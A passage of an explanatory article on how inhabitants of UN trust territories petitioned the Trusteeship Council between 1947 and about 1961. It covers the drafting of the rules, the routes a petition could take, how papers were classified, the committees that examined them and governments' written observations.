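# Petitions to the United Nations Trusteeship Council from the Inhabitants of Trust Territories

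## What were the trust territories, and how did their inhabitants gain the right to petition?

The trust territories were eleven territories in Africa and the Pacific that seven states governed under United Nations supervision after the Second World War. From 1947 their inhabitants could send complaints and requests, which the UN called petitions, directly to the UN, and some travelled to New York to make their case in person. Inhabitants of ordinary colonies had no comparable channel in those years.

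Ten of the eleven trust territories had already spent a generation under weaker international supervision. After the First World War, the victors divided up Germany's colonies and parts of the Ottoman Empire and governed them as "mandates" on behalf of the League of Nations. When the League ended in 1946, most of the remaining mandates passed into the new UN system. In Africa and the Pacific, only South West Africa, which South Africa held, stayed outside it. The eleventh territory, Somaliland, was a colony that Italy had lost in the Second World War and received back in 1950 for ten years, to prepare it for independence. The United Nations' *Article 87*, a chapter of its Repertory of Practice, counts seven territories in Africa and four in the Pacific.

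| Territory | Administering Authority | Year of UN approval |
|---|---|---|
| Togoland under British administration | United Kingdom | 1946 |
| Togoland under French administration | France | 1946 |
| Cameroons under British administration | United Kingdom | 1946 |
| Cameroons under French administration | France | 1946 |
| Tanganyika | United Kingdom | 1946 |
| Ruanda-Urundi | Belgium | 1946 |
| Somaliland | Italy | 1950 |
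| Western Samoa | New Zealand | 1946 |
| New Guinea | Australia | 1946 |
| Nauru | Australia, also for New Zealand and the United Kingdom | 1947 |
| Pacific Islands | United States | 1947 |

Each territory had its own trusteeship agreement, a treaty-like text that named the governing state, the "Administering Authority", and the terms on which it governed. Governments negotiated these agreements, and the inhabitants were not parties to them. The aims came from Article 76 of the UN Charter, which lists four: to further international peace and security; to promote the political, economic, social and educational advancement of the inhabitants and their progress towards self-government or independence; to encourage respect for human rights; and to secure equal treatment for all UN members and their nationals in social, economic and commercial matters. Petitioners relied most on the second aim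 because the Charter tied it to the "freely expressed wishes of the peoples concerned", but it also depended on the circumstances of each territory and the terms of each agreement, which gave an Administering Authority ample grounds for reply.

The Trusteeship Council, a body of governments working under the authority of the General Assembly, supervised the trust territories. Article 86 divided its seats equally between states that administered trust territories and states that did not. Every administering state had a seat, as did each permanent member of the Security Council that administered no territory, and the Assembly elected enough other members to make the two groups equal. Each member had one vote, and decisions required a simple majority. An Administering Authority accused of wrongdoing therefore helped judge the accusation, alongside the other Administering Authorities, and no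 decision could pass against their opposition unless at least one of them abstained or voted with the other side.

The constitutional basis for petitions is Article 87(b) of the Charter, under which the Assembly and the Council may "accept petitions and examine them in consultation with the administering authority". Article 87 also lets them consider the governing state's annual reports and arrange periodic visits to the territories. Article 87(b) gives the two UN organs a discretionary power but does not explicitly give the inhabitants of territories such as Togoland or Samoa a right to petition. It also involves the accused government in the examination from the start. In practice, the Council did not consider petitions separately from the annual reports. According to the United Nations study, members drew on petitions when they discussed the reports, and answered some petitions by pointing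 to what they had recommended after reading a report.

### Petitions under the League

The Covenant, the League's founding treaty, had no clause on petitions. The League's Council set a procedure by resolution in January 1923, and its central rule was that inhabitants had to petition through the government they were complaining about. That government, which the League called the mandatory power, added its comments and forwarded the petition to Geneva. If an inhabitant wrote to Geneva directly, League officials returned the letter and asked him to resubmit it through the mandatory power. Outsiders, such as a campaigning society in London, wrote to the chairman of the Permanent Mandates Commission, who could set aside petitions he thought trivial. The government concerned had six months to comment on the rest.

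The Commission was a panel of experts who served in a personal capacity, most of them from states that held no mandate. For each petition, one member acting as rapporteur read the file, compared the complaint with the government's comments, and proposed a conclusion. The Commission then advised the League's Council, which could send a recommendation to the mandatory power.

No petitioner appeared before the Commission. In 1926 its members raised the possibility of hearings, since they sometimes could not tell from written documents who was right. The mandatory powers objected, and in March 1927 the League's Council left the rules as they were.

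Almost thirty years later, a legal question arose over whether the League could have heard petitioners if it had wanted to. South Africa had refused to bring South West Africa under trusteeship. In 1950 the International Court of Justice advised that the old mandate still bound South Africa and that the General Assembly was now responsible for supervision. The degree of supervision should not exceed what had applied under the League, and the procedure should follow the League's as far as possible. After people asked to speak to the Assembly's Committee on South West Africa, the Assembly asked the Court whether granting petitioners oral hearings before the Committee would be consistent with the 1950 opinion.

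On 1 June 1956 the Court concluded, by eight votes to five, that the Committee could grant hearings to petitioners. The majority accepted that the League had never done so, but reasoned that its Council could have authorised hearings if effective supervision required them. The Assembly had taken over that authority and could use it even though the League had not. The majority read the 1950 limit as protecting the governing state from new burdens, and found that a hearing in New York added none. Hearings might even help that state, because the Committee could better identify weak petitions. South Africa had also stopped co-operating, so the Committee lacked the comments that the League's procedure relied on. The five dissenters interpreted the limit according to the League's actual practice and concluded that hearings exceeded it.

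The opinion concerned only South West Africa. The Charter had allowed a fresh start for the trust territories, and the Trusteeship Council had to decide in its first weeks how much of the League's procedure to keep.

### The Council drafts its rules, March and April 1947

Nine delegations took part, and no inhabitant of a trust territory had a seat. Australia, Belgium, France, New Zealand and the United Kingdom administered trust territories. China, Iraq, Mexico and the United States did not, though the Security Council approved the American trusteeship agreement for the Pacific Islands on 2 April, during the discussion. The Soviet Union, which disputed the validity of the trusteeship agreements, did not attend.

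Petitions were already coming in. The most important, from Western Samoa, asked for self-government. New Zealand administered the territory, and its delegate, Sir Carl Berendsen, was the Council's Vice-President. At the UN Trusteeship Council's *Fourth Meeting* (1947), on 28 March, he said the Samoans' belief that they were ready to govern themselves was a compliment to his country, and he asked for a sympathetic hearing of their case. He also insisted that nobody should examine the substance of the petition until a special representative, an official sent by the Administering Authority to speak for it, was present for New Zealand.

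At the UN Trusteeship Council's *Fifth Meeting* (1947), on 31 March, the Council's American President, Francis Sayre, proposed that petitions could be submitted through the Administering Authority, through Council representatives touring a territory, or directly to the UN Secretary-General. The second route was new, because the League had never sent visiting parties. Belgium's delegate, Pierre Ryckmans, a former administrator in Ruanda-Urundi, thought the visitors might direct petitioners to the right government office. The British delegate, Poynton, wanted local officials to settle small matters on the spot. He recalled a man who had complained to a commission of inquiry in Trinidad in 1937, after the riots there, that the oil companies would not let him strike. The man had no job and had walked some forty miles to apply for one so that he could strike.

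Poynton told the story to show how trivial complaints can be, but a man who walked forty miles for the chance to strike against an oil company may have had other concerns that the commission's secretary did not record.

Khalidy of Iraq gave the bluntest reply, telling the UN Trusteeship Council that petitions are mostly accusations and that nobody who wants to accuse Mr. X hands the accusation to Mr. X. He also thought local officials didn't need early warning, since they would nearly always know of a grievance before anyone in New York did. Liu Chieh of China thought the visitors were the most useful of the three channels, because many inhabitants had too little schooling to write a petition in the prescribed form, and because people who could get redress from the local government would not be writing to the UN. Padilla Nervo of Mexico called petitions the most important form of supervision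 from the inhabitants' point of view, and the only one in which the Council heard from them directly.

At the UN Trusteeship Council's *Sixth Meeting* (1947), on 1 April, Berendsen proposed that every petition from inside a trust territory should go through the Administering Authority, which was in substance the League's rule. He had been the official responsible for New Zealand's dependent territories for fifteen years, had attended the Mandates Commission in that role, and described himself as an enthusiast for international supervision. The day before, he had remarked that a governing power's authority "can, at times, be a fragile thing". He now granted that Khalidy's point had force, but argued that this Mr. X, the Administering Authority, was a peculiar one, responsible for order and for the welfare of many thousands of people. The Council, he said, should not create the impression that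 petitioners could go behind his back.

The proposal failed. It had little basis left, because the members had agreed without objection the previous afternoon that petitions could go directly to the Secretary-General. Even Ryckmans had said that a petition should not fail merely because it had bypassed the government. Gerig, the American delegate, treated the right to write directly as beyond doubt. Sayre pointed out that the Council could not stop a petitioner from going to the newspapers, and argued that people would avoid the official channel if it became too cumbersome.

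Delegates disagreed more over who should see a petition first, in the weeks between its arrival and the government's reply. They agreed fairly easily that an Administering Authority should have time to prepare its written comments, or "observations". France asked for three months. China and Iraq thought that too long, since the Council planned to meet only twice a year and a three-month wait could easily become six. Most delegates settled on about two months, with extensions in exceptional cases.

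Even a two-month period raised the problem of when to start counting. Poynton gave the UN Trusteeship Council the example of a group in Dar es Salaam that hands its petition to the Tanganyika administration. If the period began only when the petition reached London, he said, a suspicious person could suspect that local officials might "fool about with this petition for two or three years" first. Ryckmans wanted it to begin when a responsible local official received the petition, because the petitioner was not responsible for delays after that. Although he represented an administering government himself, he also warned that a government allowed to keep a petition until its comments were ready might use the time to press the petitioner to withdraw it. He therefore wanted governments to forward petitions to New York at once.

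He did not want UN headquarters to circulate petitions immediately. Belgium, Australia, France and New Zealand broadly agreed that the Secretary-General should hold a petition until the Administering Authority's comments arrived, so that members received both sides together. Makin of Australia feared that two months of one-sided publicity would seriously prejudice an Administering Authority and might stir up agitation in the territory. Ryckmans admitted that he had formed a false idea of the petitions he had already seen, because they had reached him without a reply.

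Padilla Nervo argued against them by citing the Security Council, whose members routinely received one state's accusations against another, on matters of war and peace, before the accused state had answered. He told the UN Trusteeship Council that he could not conceive of members writing rules to keep themselves ignorant of a document already in the building. He added that the Trusteeship Council's decisions would not be compulsory in any case. The day before, Gerig had made the shrewder point that the side heard last usually leaves the strongest impression, so early circulation might well hurt the petitioner, if it hurt anybody.

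Sayre proposed a compromise in which the Secretary-General would send an early copy only to the Council's members, and release the petition more widely once it was on the provisional agenda, with whatever comments the government had made by then. On 1 April Makin moved some way towards him, saying he would not object to members receiving the text of a petition if no supporting statement went with it before the government's comments were ready. The governing states' representatives took different positions. Ryckmans worried about coercion, Makin asked for a guarantee that petitioners could speak in support of a written petition, and Poynton offered compromises although he preferred to hold petitions back. They all agreed that the Council should take no decision before it had heard the government's side. Oral petitions were less contentious. Poynton, with support from others, wanted to limit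 speakers to what they had already put in writing, partly because he expected most of those who could reach New York to come from pressure groups. Gerig wanted the Council to keep full discretion over whom it heard.

The Trusteeship Council did not keep the League's rapporteur because its delegates represented governments, whereas members of the Mandates Commission had reported as individual experts. A single rapporteur would have meant one government reporting on another's conduct. Berendsen reminded the Council on 31 March that the judges in any dispute between a petitioner and an Administering Authority would be the governments behind the delegates, "wherever they may be". He added that delegates should, as far as they could, think of themselves as international officers, but he did not claim that this changed who gave them instructions.

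On 28 March, Sayre had proposed a milder version of the same division of labour, in which small committees of about three members would study petitions in advance and make recommendations. Each committee would include the government that the petition concerned. Khalidy liked the plan but wanted five members, for steadier judgment. Makin objected that petitioner and government alike had a right to the attention of the full UN Trusteeship Council, and that a smaller group could not assure either of them that it had weighed the case properly. Liu could accept committees that screened petitions for a plausible case, but he thought a few more days of deliberation were justified when the welfare of millions was at stake. The delegates put the plan aside and turned to the rules.

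Makin's objection depended on petitions staying few enough for the whole Council to read. The Council later gave the first examination of petitions to a small committee of governments, half of which administered trust territories, and amended its 1947 rules several times as more petitions arrived.

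## How did a petition reach the Council, and how was it sorted?

Almost any document could count as a petition. In its first weeks the Trusteeship Council did not settle on a firm definition, because most members wanted to carry the Charter's wording into the rules as broadly as they could. The rules were still broad in the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure of the Trusteeship Council* (1956). Rule 76 let the Council take up any petition that concerned a trust territory or the working of the trusteeship system, and rule 77 let anyone submit one, whether or not they lived in a trust territory. People could petition in writing or in speech (rule 78), and a written petition could be a letter, a telegram, a memorandum "or other document" (rule 79). The Council also accepted petitions addressed to the UN or one of its officials, as long as the subject was trusteeship, so petitioners did not need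 to know that the Council existed.

At first, few inhabitants petitioned the Council. Some of the petitions at its first session came from German and Italian nationals who lived, or had lived, in Tanganyika. At the third session, in 1948, only one petition came from inside a trust territory. The numbers rose once the Council began sending out Visiting Missions, parties of four who toured a group of territories on its behalf. The 1949 mission to West Africa received 275 petitions in four territories.

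The United Nations study of Article 87 lists the personal grievances people wrote about: lost property, imprisonment they thought unjust, compensation, wages, discrimination in hiring, elections, scholarships they had not received, and abuses by officials. Many petitioners wrote for themselves, while others wrote for tribal organisations, political parties, co-operatives or trade unions. By the end of its fourteenth session, in mid-1954, the Council had dealt with 1,668 petitions.

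Different rules applied to petitions from the Pacific Islands. The United States governed that territory as a "strategic area" under the Security Council, and its trusteeship agreement let it decide how far the procedures for petitions and visits applied in any place it closed for security reasons. By 1954 it had not set any such limits.

### The three routes

The Council had settled in 1947 on the three routes that its President proposed: the Secretary-General, the Administering Authority and the Visiting Mission.

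A petition sent directly to New York went to the Secretary-General, who headed the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff. The staff acknowledged it and decided what kind of document it was. In 1947 the Council had ruled, by five votes to four, that the Secretary-General should circulate petitions on receipt, without waiting for the accused government's reply. He sent the text to every member of the Council. From January 1949, when people sent whole manuscripts or pamphlets, he circulated a summary and kept the original for any member who wanted it. The Council, or its President between sessions, could order him to circulate the full text. He could not comment on the merits of a petition unless the Council had asked him for a special study.

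A petitioner could instead hand the petition to the Administering Authority, which Rule 83 obliged to pass it on "promptly", with or without comments, or with a note that comments would follow. The Council did not define "promptly" as a number of days. It normally took up a petition only if the Administering Authority had received it at least two months before the session. For petitions that came through the government, the Council adopted Ryckmans's view that the two months ran from the day the competent local official received the petition.

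Visiting Missions were the only way for people from outside the administration to investigate a complaint where it had happened. Administering states nominated two of a mission's four members, and other states nominated the other two. Each mission covered one region, so a territory could expect a visit about every three years. A mission could accept petitions during its visit and investigate those it thought deserved investigation, after consulting the Administering Authority's local representative. The Council also gave missions petitions it had already received, including the early Ewe petitions from Togoland and the Bakweri people's claims to land in the Cameroons under British administration. A mission had to send each petition it accepted to the Secretary-General, give a copy to the local authorities, and pass on any remarks it had.

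People in Somaliland could also take petitions to the UN Advisory Council, which was stationed there when Italy took over the territory in 1950 and had members from Colombia, Egypt and the Philippines. At the Trusteeship Council's ninth session, delegates asked whether the Advisory Council might deal with some of these petitions locally. Those who spoke thought it could not, because the Trusteeship Council could not delegate its powers over petitions, and the Advisory Council had to send the papers on to New York.

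### What happened to the petitioner's name

The routes differed in who received a petition first, but much the same people ended up reading it. A petition sent through the government was in official hands from the start. When a petition went through a Visiting Mission, the local authorities received a copy under rule 84. When one went straight to New York, the Secretary-General circulated it to all Council members, including the Administering Authority. That government then had to establish the facts in the territory before it could write its observations.

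In 1954 the Standing Committee on Petitions, the six-member body that by then examined petitions before the Council did, wanted to speed up the governments' replies. It suggested that the Secretariat send a copy of each petition to the territory's government when it wrote to the government in London, Paris or Brussels. The Council approved the committee's conclusions. Petitioners did not have to submit complaints through the local officials they accused, but those officials' government would receive a copy.

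This was more than deference to governments, because the Charter obliged the UN to consult the Administering Authority, and a government could hardly answer a charge of wrongful dismissal without knowing who had lost the job. But people in the territories had reasons to be afraid, and some asked the UN to keep their names, or the whole subject of the petition, from local officials.

The Secretariat asked the Council at its fourth session, in early 1949, what to do with such requests. Following the Council's answer, the staff first wrote back to the petitioner, explaining that local officials and the Administering Authority necessarily learned of every petition once it went to the Council, and asking whether the petitioner still wanted to send it. If the petitioner went ahead but refused to have the name disclosed, the petition went to the committee that did the preliminary sorting, which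 was then an ad hoc one. If that committee thought the subject deserved the Council's attention, it passed the petition on without the name.

The arrangement kept a petitioner's name confidential but did not necessarily conceal their identity. Any district officer who read the rest of the page would recognise a clerk who complained about his own dismissal, or a widow who complained about her own field. The first reply from New York also, in effect, warned petitioners, and the Council did not count those who gave up after reading it. The procedure remained an instruction to the staff, and the 1956 rules contain no provision on confidential petitions, so a petitioner who studied the rules would not have learned that it existed.

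Some petitioners did not sign their names. Delegates had argued about anonymous petitions since the first session. Some thought that a person might have honest reasons to withhold his name, since signing could harm him, and that an unsigned paper could still matter politically. Others thought "anonymous petition" was a contradiction in terms, because a petition is a request from an identifiable person. The Council wrote no rule, and its staff had no instructions. The 1948 mission to East Africa brought back a number of unsigned papers and forwarded them as petitions. In 1949 the Council went over the same arguments and decided only that it would not publish anonymous papers as documents for general distribution unless it specifically chose to. It usually took note of them and did nothing more.

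Whether a petition was anonymous could be disputed. At the sixth session, in 1950, the preliminary committee asked the Council to rule on a petition that the Administering Authority regarded as anonymous. The committee wanted to know whether members should accept it and deal with it as if its author had signed it. According to the United Nations record of the debate, Sir Alan Burns of the United Kingdom backed an American proposal and thought the question depended entirely on the petition's being anonymous. He added that the Council had a duty to help the Administering Authority lead the people towards self-government. Ingles of the Philippines opposed the proposal, arguing that the committee had made no recommendation and had come to the Council for a decision.

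Under a rule the Council finally adopted in 1952, the Secretary-General circulated anonymous petitions to members, but nobody examined them individually unless the Standing Committee or the Council decided otherwise. A petitioner who feared the district officer could still write anonymously but would not receive a reply.

### How the Secretariat and the committees sorted the papers

The class into which a paper fell determined nearly everything that happened to it afterwards. The position from 1952 to 1957 was as follows.

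| Kind of paper | Rule | Treatment | First decision | Power to change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particular request, complaint or grievance | 85(1) | Individual examination and a Council resolution (the "established procedure") | Secretary-General | Standing Committee, then the Council |
| General question already before the Council, or anonymous paper | 85(2) | Circulation to members; no individual examination | Secretary-General | Standing Committee, then the Council |
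| Letter for information, or one that added nothing to an earlier petition | 24 | Circulation to members | Secretary-General | Standing Committee, then the Council |
| Dispute for the territory's courts | 81 | Normally inadmissible | The Council, on the committee's advice | The Council |
| Manifestly inconsequential petition | 85(4) | A summary in a list | Secretary-General | The Council |
| Paper meant for a Visiting Mission's own information | 84(2) | Stayed with the mission | The mission | No provision for review |

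Petitioners had no part in any of these decisions, and the Council gave them no means of contesting one. The power to reverse them was also limited. Under rule 90, the Standing Committee could move a general or anonymous petition into the established procedure, and the Council could do so if the committee had not. But three of the committee's six members administered trust territories, and the committee followed the Council's voting rules, under which a proposal failed if the vote tied twice. Those three could therefore keep a general petition where it was by voting together, at least until the full Council considered it. The Council was also evenly split between administering and non-administering members.

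Trivial petitions were the easiest to deal with. A 1947 proposal would have barred petitions that were abusive, trivial or anonymous, that repeated a recent petition, or that conflicted with the Charter. Most members found this too rigid, because people could disagree about what counted as abusive. They later agreed that the Secretary-General should leave out "manifestly inconsequential" petitions, but he had to give members a list summarising each one so that any of them could object. The lists were short. The United Nations' *Petitions received by the Secretary-General which were considered manifestly inconsequential* (1955), for example, is two pages long.

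Under Rule 81, a petition was normally inadmissible if it challenged the judgment of a competent court or raised a dispute that the courts could settle. The rule made one exception, for petitions arguing that a law was incompatible with the Charter or the trusteeship agreement, even if the courts had already applied that law. A prisoner could therefore ask the Council to examine the law under which he had been convicted, but not the verdict.

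For years the Council rarely used the rule to bar petitions from examination. When a case fell under the rule, members generally examined the file anyway to see whether any part of the complaint lay outside the courts' jurisdiction, and made recommendations on any such part. They then adopted a short resolution saying that the rest was a matter for the courts and called for no recommendation, so the petitioner received an answer even when the Council recommended nothing.

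### General questions

The most important category of petition came out of a review in early 1952. The year before, a cable circulated by the United Nations (1951) had counted about 600 petitions since 1947 and reported "no serious difficulties" in handling them. The General Assembly was less satisfied because petitions waited too long, and the Council appointed a committee to review its procedure. The committee attributed part of the problem to the breadth of rule 79. Almost any document counted as a petition, so the Council was putting many kinds of papers through a slow process designed for grievances.

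It proposed to keep that process for papers that contained requests, complaints or grievances and asked the Council to act. If a petition concerned a general problem on which the Council had already taken a decision or made a recommendation, members would receive the full text, but nobody would examine it individually. The Council would bear such petitions in mind when it discussed the annual report on the territory. The Council adopted the change in mid-1952, provisionally at first.

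The same amendments helped people whose letters were not petitions, because members now received the letters themselves instead of only a list of them. Petitioners with general grievances were worse off. Rule 86 required an Administering Authority to send complete written observations only on petitions under the established procedure, so it no longer had to comment in writing on petitions about general questions.

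The case for no longer treating general petitions individually is good but limited. The Council held two regular sessions a year, and each petition under the established procedure needed a summary, the government's observations, questions to its representative, a draft resolution and a vote. At the end of 1954, even with the new category in place, 342 such petitions were waiting. Much of the individual treatment of general petitions had lacked substance anyway. Between its fifth and seventh sessions, the Council adopted 51 resolutions telling petitioners that their general points had been, or would be, studied with the annual reports. In 1951 it took account of 97 petitions on the Ewe question in one resolution. Sending identical replies to several hundred people who want the same change of policy does little for any of them, and the Council made its policy recommendations when it considered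 the annual reports.

The Standing Committee, which worked with the category for two years, was less sure. Reporting to the Council in 1954, it granted that some general petitions raised nothing new, but the category also included complaints from important people and organisations about how the main issues in their territory were handled. The committee argued that an opinion the Council had given at one session did not settle the matter for good, because circumstances changed and the inhabitants' views were one of the chief things to consider.

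That comes close to an argument against the category itself. The test in rule 85(2) was whether the Council had dealt with a question, but people could still have a grievance long after it had. If a policy stayed in force and people kept objecting, each new objection was more likely to be classed as general, and so to go unanswered, because others had objected before. The committee proposed a more modest remedy. It asked the Secretariat to add an annex to its working paper on each territory, listing under headings the problems raised in general petitions, so that members could refer to them when debating the annual report. The Council agreed.

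### Papers that the missions kept

Another change in 1952 had larger effects. The original rule 84 assumed that papers given to a Visiting Mission were petitions, which the mission had to forward. But missions received many letters, resolutions and memoranda whose writers seemed to want the visitors to know their opinions and take them into account. The 1951 mission to East Africa and several committees raised the problem. The Council responded with a one-sentence rule, 84(2), that let each mission decide which papers were for its own information and which were petitions to send to New York.

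The next mission, which went to West Africa in 1952, used it at once. According to the United Nations study of Article 87, the mission received 2,899 communications on the unification of the Ewe and considered most of them intended for its own use. The official total for all petitions the Council dealt with in its first fourteen sessions is only 1,668, so it is a poor measure of how many people wrote to the UN.

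In August and September 1955, a mission toured the two Togolands to report to the General Assembly and the Council on their unification and the future of the British territory. According to the United Nations supplement covering that period, the mission received more than 200,000 communications, mostly slogans and statements supporting one political outcome or another. It forwarded fewer than 100 as petitions and kept the rest for its own information.

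The established procedure could not have handled 200,000 papers. Four people could not have read them properly in those two months, at more than 3,000 a day. A slogan on a slip of paper can also fairly be treated as closer to a ballot than to a complaint, and the mission's job was to judge what the population wanted. Not counting as petitioners had one advantage for the writers. The duty to give the local authorities a copy applied only to petitions, so a paper that stayed with the mission did not have to pass through the district office.

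A paper that the mission set aside left almost no trace. Only papers that the mission forwarded had to be circulated to the Council. For the others, the government did not have to submit observations, and the Secretary-General did not have to tell the writer what the Council had done. A person who had put a real grievance in the wrong words, or in a bundle with a thousand others, depended on the mission to notice it. The Council could question a mission about its report, but its rules included no procedure for reviewing the papers that the mission had set aside.

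### The Committee on Classification of Communications

Missions could hold back papers that people gave them on tour, but not mail sent to New York. About 4,500 communications arrived between the beginning of January 1957 and the opening of the nineteenth session that March, adding to the many petitions the Council had carried over unexamined from earlier sessions. The Council first asked India and the United States to go through the new arrivals. It then had Belgium, Guatemala, Haiti and Italy review the whole procedure, and on 8 July 1957 it adopted their main proposal, a two-member Committee on Classification of Communications. It made the committee temporary, for a year at a time, and left the rules of procedure unchanged.

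The committee started work on 23 July. It read the original of each communication with the Secretariat's help and provisionally classified it. When many general petitions arrived from one territory, it condensed them into a single document, arranged by subject, with the petitioners' names and the dates and places of writing. When many petitions concerned the same incident, it also combined them into one document, but it had to reproduce the petitioners' exact words on the facts, and it sent the government three typed copies of each petition in full.

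Petitions that combined general questions with specific complaints were harder to sort. A petitioner might write at length about colonial policy and mention, as an example, that the police had beaten his brother. The committee then had to decide whether the petition was essentially general, partly by checking whether an earlier petition about the same incident had gone through the established procedure. If one had, a footnote referring to it was enough. This worked only if the earlier petition had been a full one. Members of the Standing Committee and the Council could ask to see any original or to have it reproduced separately.

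By the end of the twenty-fourth session, in 1959, the committee had sorted 13,639 communications. The United Nations supplement for the period lists 11,784 general-question petitions, 691 letters under rule 24, and 16 inconsequential communications, which leaves 1,148 specific petitions. General questions thus made up 86 per cent of the total, compared with about 16 per cent of the 1,668 petitions that the Council had dealt with by 1954. The later figure covers everything received and the earlier one only what the Council disposed of, but the gap is too large for that difference to explain.

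The committee also revived rule 81, recommending that 555 of the 13,639 communications be ruled inadmissible because they belonged before the courts. It then reviewed 1,131 older petitions that the Secretary-General had already circulated and that were awaiting examination. All but 63 of them concerned the Cameroons under French administration. The committee kept 173 under the established procedure, moved 333 to general questions and 78 to rule 24, and found 547, nearly half, inadmissible. The Council thus took most of these petitions out of the queue, though some of the petitioners had every reason to expect an answer. Members had earlier used rule 81 to justify a short reply after looking at a case, but now it was a way to clear the list.

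The Standing Committee checked these decisions and changed only three of the 13,639 provisional classifications. All three were letters under rule 24 that it wanted to put through the established procedure. It upheld the entire reclassification of the older petitions, and the Council approved. The two members and their staff may have sorted with great care, but it is at least as likely that the committee, already behind with its own work, had little time to reopen decisions that shortened its agenda.

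The number of petitions fell as territories became independent. In the last three sessions in which it worked, the Classification Committee, by then made up of Australia and the United Arab Republic, handled 1,751 communications. At the twenty-seventh session, in 1961, a few months before Tanganyika's independence, the Indian delegate suggested ending the Standing Committee on Petitions. The Soviet delegate wanted to abolish both committees. According to the United Nations summary, he argued that their examination of petitions had become "a mere formality", often consisting of referring the petitioner to the Administering Authority's observations. The Australian delegate thought it too optimistic to expect so few petitions that the Council could read them all itself. The Council voted eight to none, with five abstentions, to postpone the decision on the Standing Committee. Nobody defended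 the Classification Committee, and the President declared it abolished.

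## How was a petition examined, and what answer came back?

From 1952, a complaint that passed the sorting stage went first to a committee of six governments and then to the full Council, and the Secretary-General wrote to tell the petitioner the result. The Council took five years to arrive at this procedure, and did so under pressure from the General Assembly, where states that governed no trust territory held most of the votes.

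### From the full Council to a committee of six

At first the Council read the petitions itself. It sometimes appointed an ad hoc committee to look through the petitions on the agenda, check whether the Council could accept them and suggest an order for considering them, but the 1947 rules barred these committees from commenting on the substance. This worked while there were few petitions. The Council dealt with 119 in its first five sessions, up to July 1949.

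The 1949 mission to West Africa brought back 275 petitions, too many for that method. Early in 1950 the Council unanimously amended rule 90 to let the ad hoc committee study a petition together with the government's comments, ask the government's representative or the petitioner for more information, and recommend an answer. The Council dealt with 356 petitions in its two sessions that year, about three times as many as in all its earlier sessions together.

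In late 1950 several delegates to the General Assembly complained that the Council had decided many petitions after hearing only a few spoken remarks from the governments concerned. In resolution 435 (V), the Assembly asked the Council to consider making the ad hoc committee a standing one that could meet between sessions, and asking governments to comment on petitions within two months of receiving them. In the summer of 1951 the Council adopted a softened version of the two-month request and put off the decision on the committee.

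The Assembly's next resolution, 552 (VI), was firmer. It recommended that the Council create a standing committee to examine each petition within a set period after the government received it. The committee should have the government's comments, volunteered or requested, and could consult any other official or authoritative source it thought useful. It should then propose a decision on each petition. The resolution also recommended that Administering Authorities report every year on what they had done about the Council's recommendations on petitions, unless the Council excused them.

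In the spring of 1952 the Council set up the Standing Committee on Petitions, which gave the Assembly most of what it had asked for, but not a deadline for the committee to finish with a petition. The rules did set a time limit for the government's comments.

The record of an early meeting of the UN Trusteeship Council's Standing Committee lists its members as Australia, New Zealand and the United States, which administered territories, and China, El Salvador and the Soviet Union, which did not. Italy was not a member, but its delegate sat at the table at the chairman's invitation. This was normal, because a government always had a representative present when its territory was under discussion.

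Members of the committee could vote on complaints against their own governments. In 1960 its administering members were Belgium, the United Kingdom and the United States. By the United Nations' count, the Council dealt with 469 specific petitions at its summer session that year, and 158 of them concerned territories that one of those three governed. The Council's 1952 rules allowed a President who thought it improper to preside over petitions from his own state's territory to hand the chair to the Vice-President. Rule 90, which governed the committee, had no equivalent provision for members.

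### The government's reply

Suppose a clerk in Tanganyika wrote to the United Nations in 1954, claiming that his superiors had dismissed him unjustly. The clerk is invented, but the rules and session dates that follow are real.

Suppose the British government received the clerk's petition from the Secretary-General on 1 September 1954. Rule 86 gave it three months to send written observations, so they were due by 1 December. This limit was new, and the Council had reached it in stages.

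| Year | What the rules asked of the government |
|---|---|
| 1947 | If it wished to comment, to do so fourteen days before the session where possible |
| 1951 | To comment in writing, as far as possible fourteen days before the session, with a separate request to do so within two months of receipt |
| 1952 | To comment in writing within two months, as far as possible |
| 1954 | To send complete and precise written observations within three months |

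The changes gave the government more time at the last stage and removed the words "as far as possible". The Standing Committee had asked for both. In 1954 it told the Council that governments met the two-month limit only in exceptional cases, and that their comments sometimes lacked detail or skipped points the petitioner had raised. Members then had to question the government's representative at length to get the missing facts, which delayed every other petition on the list.

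The government now had three months to answer a petition, but the cut-off for the agenda was still two months before the session. The reply to a petition that arrived just before the cut-off could therefore come a month into a session that lasted only six to nine weeks.

Rule 86 contained no penalty for a government that sent no observations. The petitioner suffered instead, because the committee did not examine a petition without them. In 1960 it left three petitions from Ruanda-Urundi and two from the Cameroons under British administration unexamined for that reason. Earlier, France and the United Kingdom had refused to comment on petitions from a banned Cameroonian party, and the committee had set those aside too, although the Soviet delegate argued that it should examine them anyway. The committee's reading of the Charter's phrase "in consultation with" let a government stop an examination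 by declining to take part in it.

### In the committee

The Standing Committee usually began work two to four weeks before a session. In the clerk's case that meant late December 1954 or early January 1955, since the Council's next session opened on 25 January.

The members had the clerk's letter, but they started from a working paper in which the Secretariat summarised the petition, the British observations and any other official information on the matter. If the paper left gaps, the committee could draft questions for the government or ask the Secretariat for a study. The committee could finish a case before the session only if the government agreed to go ahead without its special representative.

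Otherwise the case waited until that official reached New York. Members questioned him, and the Secretariat added his answers to the working paper. It then wrote a first draft of a resolution from what the members had said. Members rarely submitted formal drafts of their own. The revised working paper and the draft resolutions became the committee's report to the Council, so the Secretariat wrote much of the text the delegates voted on.

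The clerk had no part in any of this unless someone asked him. The 1950 version of rule 90 had expressly let the committee seek more information from a petitioner. The 1954 version named the government, its special representative and the Secretariat, but not petitioners. It did not forbid the committee to write to a petitioner, and the Council could still send a petitioner to the committee for a hearing. But the ordinary procedure gave the clerk no chance to see the British observations and answer them before the committee decided. The procedure now largely favored the governing states, which in 1947 had feared one-sidedness against themselves and asked the Council to hold petitions back until their comments arrived.

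The committee worked mostly from documents, most of them official. If a clerk disputed a dismissal, the government could hardly establish the facts without asking the people who had made it. The special representative usually had no first-hand knowledge of such a case, but he could explain the regulations, and the delegates questioning him had never worked in Tanganyika. A determined delegate could still make good use of an evasive answer, and the committee's complaint about incomplete observations is evidence that some tried.

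Committee members settled disagreements by voting. A UN Trusteeship Council report from early 1958 covers three papers that the staff had classed as needing no individual examination, including one from Barnabé Ntunguka and one from a Somali party, the Fronte nazionale Somalo. The committee voted on proposals to examine each paper as a full petition. It rejected two of them, each by three votes to one with two abstentions, and the third by four votes to two.

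### The vote and the letter

The full Council then voted on the draft resolutions. Any member could ask for a roll call, which put each government's vote on record, or for separate votes on parts of a text.

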